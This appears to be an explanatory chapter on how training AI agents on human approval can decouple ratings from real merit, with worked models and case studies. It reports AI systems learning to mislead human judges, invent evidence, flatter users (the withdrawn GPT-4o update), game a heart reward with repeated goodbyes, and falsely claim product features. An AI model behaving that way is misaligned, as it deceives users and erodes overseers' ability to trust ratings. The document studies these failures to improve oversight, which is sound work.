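*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an option between rewarding every step and rewarding only the final result, with a label after every few steps. In a plan, these labels work best at points where there is something to measure. An agent moving a database could first copy 1% of the records and compare them with the originals. The overseer would then judge the result of that test instead of predicting how the whole move will go.

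### Combining the two

Combining the two kinds of feedback by adding their scores can give a wrong solution a higher reward than a right one. Suppose the share of approved steps counts for 80% of the reward and the final answer for 20%. A solution with nine of its ten steps approved and a wrong answer scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A solution with a right answer but only five of its ten steps approved scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60. Adding ten harmless, approved steps to the first solution could raise its score to 0.76. A smaller weight on steps does not always help, since a 10% weight made the answers worse in the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, while a 20% weight improved them in the study of abductive reasoning.

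Ye and colleagues use the step scores to choose training examples instead of adding them to the reward. Their method keeps right answers with well-rated steps and wrong answers with badly rated steps, and drops many of the cases where the two signals conflict. It would probably drop both solutions in the example above. The method improved accuracy by almost two percentage points over comparable training on answers alone, and it also improved the reasoning.

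The filter is fairly weak. It discarded the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores, which removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%. The share of flawed solutions among the right answers fell from 26% to about 18%. A weak judge of steps can still improve training if developers use it to select examples and base the reward on a reliable check of the answer.

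An overseer can do the same with finished plans by training only on those that looked sound beforehand and then succeeded. This excludes lucky successes and plans that merely read well. It also discards sound plans that failed through bad luck (20 of the 50 in the earlier example), so it suits agents that produce many plans. The method works only if the overseer recorded their judgment of the steps before learning the result.

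## What happens to approval when AI is trained to win it

Suppose an overseer finds from good records that the plans they approve succeed more often than the ones they reject. That finding holds for the plans in the records. If a developer then uses the overseer's approval as a training reward, the agent learns to give its plans whatever features raise approval, including ones unrelated to success, so approval may stop predicting results.

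### Merit and surface appeal

A simple model treats the rating $R$ of a plan as the sum of two parts, $R = M + A$. Merit $M$ is the value of the result the plan would produce. Surface appeal $A$ is everything else that raises the rating, such as the tidy layouts that Planorama's users preferred even when they did not help. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_A$, then

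$$\text{corr}(R, M) = \frac{\sigma_M}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_A^2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M \mid R = x] = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_A^2}\,x,$$

with all three quantities measured from their averages. If the standard deviations are equal, the correlation is 0.71 and half of any extra rating is merit. Someone who picks from a fixed set of plans can rely on these figures, although the top pick will still disappoint anyone who takes its rating at face value. Training is different because it changes the plans.

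Suppose that in each round of training a developer keeps the higher-rated half of the plans, and the agent learns to write plans like those. The agent soon runs out of ways to make its plans better but keeps finding ways to make them more appealing. In the table, the standard deviation of merit therefore starts at 1 and halves each round, while the standard deviation of appeal stays at 1.

| Rounds of training | Average rating | Average merit | Correlation between rating and merit |
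|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 4.45 | 0.81 | 0.03 |

An overseer who measured the link between approval and merit before training would expect merit to account for half of the 4.45-point rise in approval, or about 2.2 points. Merit actually rises by 0.81 points, nearly all of it in the first two rounds. The ratings now reflect merit less because the plans differ mostly in appeal, not because the overseer has become less careful.

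Merit can also fall if some features raise appeal but lower merit. Suppose that leaving out a known risk lowers a plan's merit by 1 point but raises its appeal by 3. The rating rises by 2, so training favours the omission.

In practice, developers usually add a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the language model's answers, the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that testing the reward model on existing ratings is not enough, because it must also be reliable for the unusual answers that the language model will produce during training.

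### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training AI to win human approval makes its wrong answers harder to catch. One small model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. For each task, people judged 250 answers from before the training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

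The researchers trained the story model once with a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbots and once with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, to imitate reviewers, who typically ran two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | Catch rate for wrong answers |
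|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 53% → 30% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 59% → 35% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 70% → 52% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. After training, the story model invented convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the reviewers' errors.

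However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task were never given the story. The model that answered the questions received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to find the answer. In terms of the simple model, the ratings reflected almost no merit, so training could raise only appeal. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

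Chandna and colleagues attribute the entire original effect to the missing text, but one of their own tests contradicts this. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or prompting must therefore have mattered too. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgments, so their work weakens the programming result without refuting it.

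The original authors told them that limited information is realistic, because people with little time cannot check long documents. That describes many approvers well, but not how a careful developer would train a model, so the percentages in the table are a bad guide to ordinary training. The experiment is better evidence about cases where neither the agent nor the person rating it has the facts, so the agent can improve its rating only by sounding right.

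### Products that learned from their users' reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. After the update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

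In the update's review, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. The company had no test for flattery. Much like the new reward, the user trial measured whether people liked the answers, so it could not show whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI had changed several things at once and gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data.

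Meta measured the effect of a similar reward directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on this prediction, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with how often users sent hearts. New users who sent more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week, and answers that scored well for hearts generally scored well for helpfulness.

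The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the heart prediction had in the reward, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

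Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in them had been twice as likely to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the largest weight, it sometimes did so again and again to a user who was still typing, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The prediction of hearts remained accurate in the sense that hearts did increase. What broke was the link between hearts and helpfulness, which a correlation of 0.95 with hearts could not protect. (Another reward model scored helpfulness, so this is not a measured outcome either. Han and colleagues do not report whether users of the trained versions stayed longer.)

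Training on approval can also work. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight new versions it released raised user engagement in week-long randomized trials, by up to 19.4% on one measure. The reward came mainly from trained raters' preferences, and users' reactions were secondary because they were so noisy. The team also removed comparisons in which the answers differed greatly in length or number of emojis, collected new ratings for each version, and tested each version on real users before building the next. These precautions leave training fewer ways to win approval without improving the chatbot, and they make it clear quickly when training has stopped helping. But the trials measured engagement, which can rise without the chatbot being good for its users.

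### When users approve of what they later regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to search more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

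Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on the AI's advice or value judgments, for example by sending their partner a message the AI had written. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers identified such cases, which was often by users' expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. People who see the consequences therefore lower their approval only if they recognize them as bad.

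Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind that Anthropic uses in training. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgment. So a reward model that is also trained to favor honesty and harmlessness doesn't necessarily pick up all of the bias in users' ratings, although this one did not correct it.

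Training models to compete for approval can make them more deceptive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, while a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception increased even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Because the audiences were simulated, the effects may be larger or smaller with real people.

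### Asking for the rating after the consequences

People who rate a plan or a piece of advice before anyone acts on it are giving foresight feedback. Hindsight feedback comes after they have seen the consequences. It is often too slow or too dangerous to wait for real consequences, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating them. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has five steps:

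1. The AI system talks to a user and gives advice.
2. The user, who may be simulated, decides what to do.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result of that decision.
4. A rater sees the conversation and the simulated result, and chooses between two such interactions.
5. Developers train the system on these choices with the usual RLHF methods.

The main experiment was about shopping. A chatbot could see the prices and eight features of each of three products, such as televisions. The customer could not see the features and had to ask about them. The customer had one firm requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, the world model and the rater, and produced 10,000 comparisons for training.

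The researchers measured outcomes by the true utility of the purchase. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

| How the chatbot learned | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
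|---|---|---|
| Ratings right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a smaller world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed, and they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 model whose resolution was not specified and claimed that it had 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model, which did have 8K. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on immediate ratings made the chatbots more indifferent to the truth. It tested the same small models, so the result adds detail but is not independent confirmation.

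### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific, gave each a shopping task and randomly assigned them to one of two chatbots. Participants chose what to ask, read answers the chatbot had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5, once before and once after learning whether the product met their requirement.

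| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart. Those ratings predicted individual outcomes for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005) but not detectably for the one trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). With 100 people per chatbot, these p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07, though the second could be negative. If both are positive, they differ by only about two standard errors, so the evidence that training on immediate ratings weakened the link between ratings and outcomes is suggestive, and much weaker than the evidence that it made outcomes worse.

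The participants spent imaginary money on products that a researcher had told them to want. They tested the finished chatbots but did not provide the ratings used in training. To check that the simulated rater was realistic, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten pairs of conversations. The simulated rater's choice matched the majority's all ten times. This is encouraging, but with only ten pairs, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 74%.

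### Why hindsight should help, and when it will not

The formal argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $s$ be the facts of the world, such as which television has 8K, and $z$ the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Let $U(s,z)$ be the value the customer will get, given those facts and the choice that $z$ leads them to make. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big],$$

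where $b$ is what the customer believes about the facts and $P_W$ is what the world model predicts. The chatbot can influence $z$. With foresight, this changes both what the customer does and how good they expect the result to be. With hindsight, it changes only what they do. If a chatbot makes a customer 90% sure that a cheap television has 8K when it does not, the purchase has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and, with an accurate world model, a hindsight value of −1.

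Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far ahead the rater needs to see. If the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, and each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the part they miss can change the comparison by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 18 if the rater sees no later steps, 6.3 after ten and 0.09 after fifty. The theorem assumes that the rater tends to prefer the better of the results they see. It covers how much of the future the rater sees, but not whether the simulated future is right.

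Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do little harm because the chatbot's words cannot affect them. This is true of random errors. If the world model is right about the required feature with probability $q$, a bad purchase appears to be worth $1-2q$ on average and a good purchase at the best price $2q-1$, so honest advice still scores higher whenever $q$ is above one half. Its advantage shrinks from 2 points at perfect accuracy to 1.2 at 80%. The result with the smaller world model is consistent with this, since true utility fell by an amount that chance could explain.

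Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the simulation always treats unspecified features as present, it will reward the chatbot for recommending products with unspecified features. The chatbot cannot change the simulation, but over thousands of rounds it can learn where the simulation's predictions are too optimistic. An agent that writes plans could similarly learn to exploit a world model that underestimates how often data transfers fail.

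Shopping is also an unusually easy case, because the result of a purchase depended on a short table of features. Simulating a research proposal would require the world model to predict the result of an experiment, which AI models have done badly in the natural sciences. Software plans are between the two in difficulty, and for many, a trial run in a sandbox would be better than a simulation.

An accurate account of a choice's consequences can still leave out what matters. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. A rater who sees only that the racks adjust has no reason to object. Someone rating a plan should therefore also see how a plausible alternative would have turned out.

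Hindsight also makes the reward depend on results, which MONA is designed to avoid. This helps against plans that only sound good, but it can reward an unacceptable step that produces a good measured result, unless the overseer can still veto that step.

### Checking a random sample of real results

A simpler remedy is to choose some approved plans at random and measure their actual results instead of rereading the plans. Wen and colleagues point out that developers often discover a bad model by looking at a few examples, but that this may fail if the model has learned to mislead people, because it could mislead the developers too.

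The sample has to be random because the failures people notice without checking are the obvious ones, and training on approval favours failures that nobody notices. Whoever measures the result should not see the plan's rating. As with pilots, the results should not be used in the training reward.

The sample needs enough cases, but they can be a small share of the plans. Suppose the success rate among approved plans falls from 60% to 45% after a round of training. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, a team needs about 170 checked results from before the change and 170 from after it. For an agent that completes 3,400 approved plans a month, 170 is one plan in twenty.

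### Signs that approval is losing its value

The clearest warning is approval that rises while outcomes stay flat. Here is an invented example with 100 plans before training on approval and 100 after it, assuming that someone also finds out how the rejected plans would have turned out:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that would succeed | 50 | 50 |
| Plans approved | 60 | 85 |
| Approved plans that succeed | 40 | 44 |
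| Approved plans that fail | 20 | 41 |
| Success rate among approved plans | 67% | 52% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 18% |

The agent is no better than before, but a manager who counts successful projects would see an improvement from 40 to 44. Failures have doubled, and approval now barely predicts whether a plan will succeed, since 52% of approved plans succeed and 50% of all plans would if carried out.

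Other signs can appear before enough outcomes are in:

- Ratings fall when overseers rate the same plans again after seeing the results, as they did for the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings.
- Some feature of the text spreads quickly without a reason in the work. Goodbyes were the example at Meta. In plans it might be longer risk sections that name no particular risk, or fewer questions and admissions of doubt.
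- Two scores that used to rise together move apart. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques like those people write. Late in training, the score for its critiques kept rising while its outcome reward fell, because it was repeating the same critique over and over.
- People who study a few plans closely become uneasy while the quick ratings stay high, as happened before the release of the GPT-4o update.
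- Overseers catch fewer planted faults when the agent itself writes the faulty plans in its current style.

Approval can also rise while outcomes stay flat because overseers have become more lenient, or because the tasks have become harder while the plans improved. To tell these causes apart, a team can have the old and new versions of the agent plan the same tasks, then ask overseers to rate the mixed plans without knowing which version wrote each one. If the overseers have only become more lenient, both versions will get similar ratings. If the new plans get higher ratings but turn out no better when someone carries out both sets, the agent has learned to win approval without planning better.
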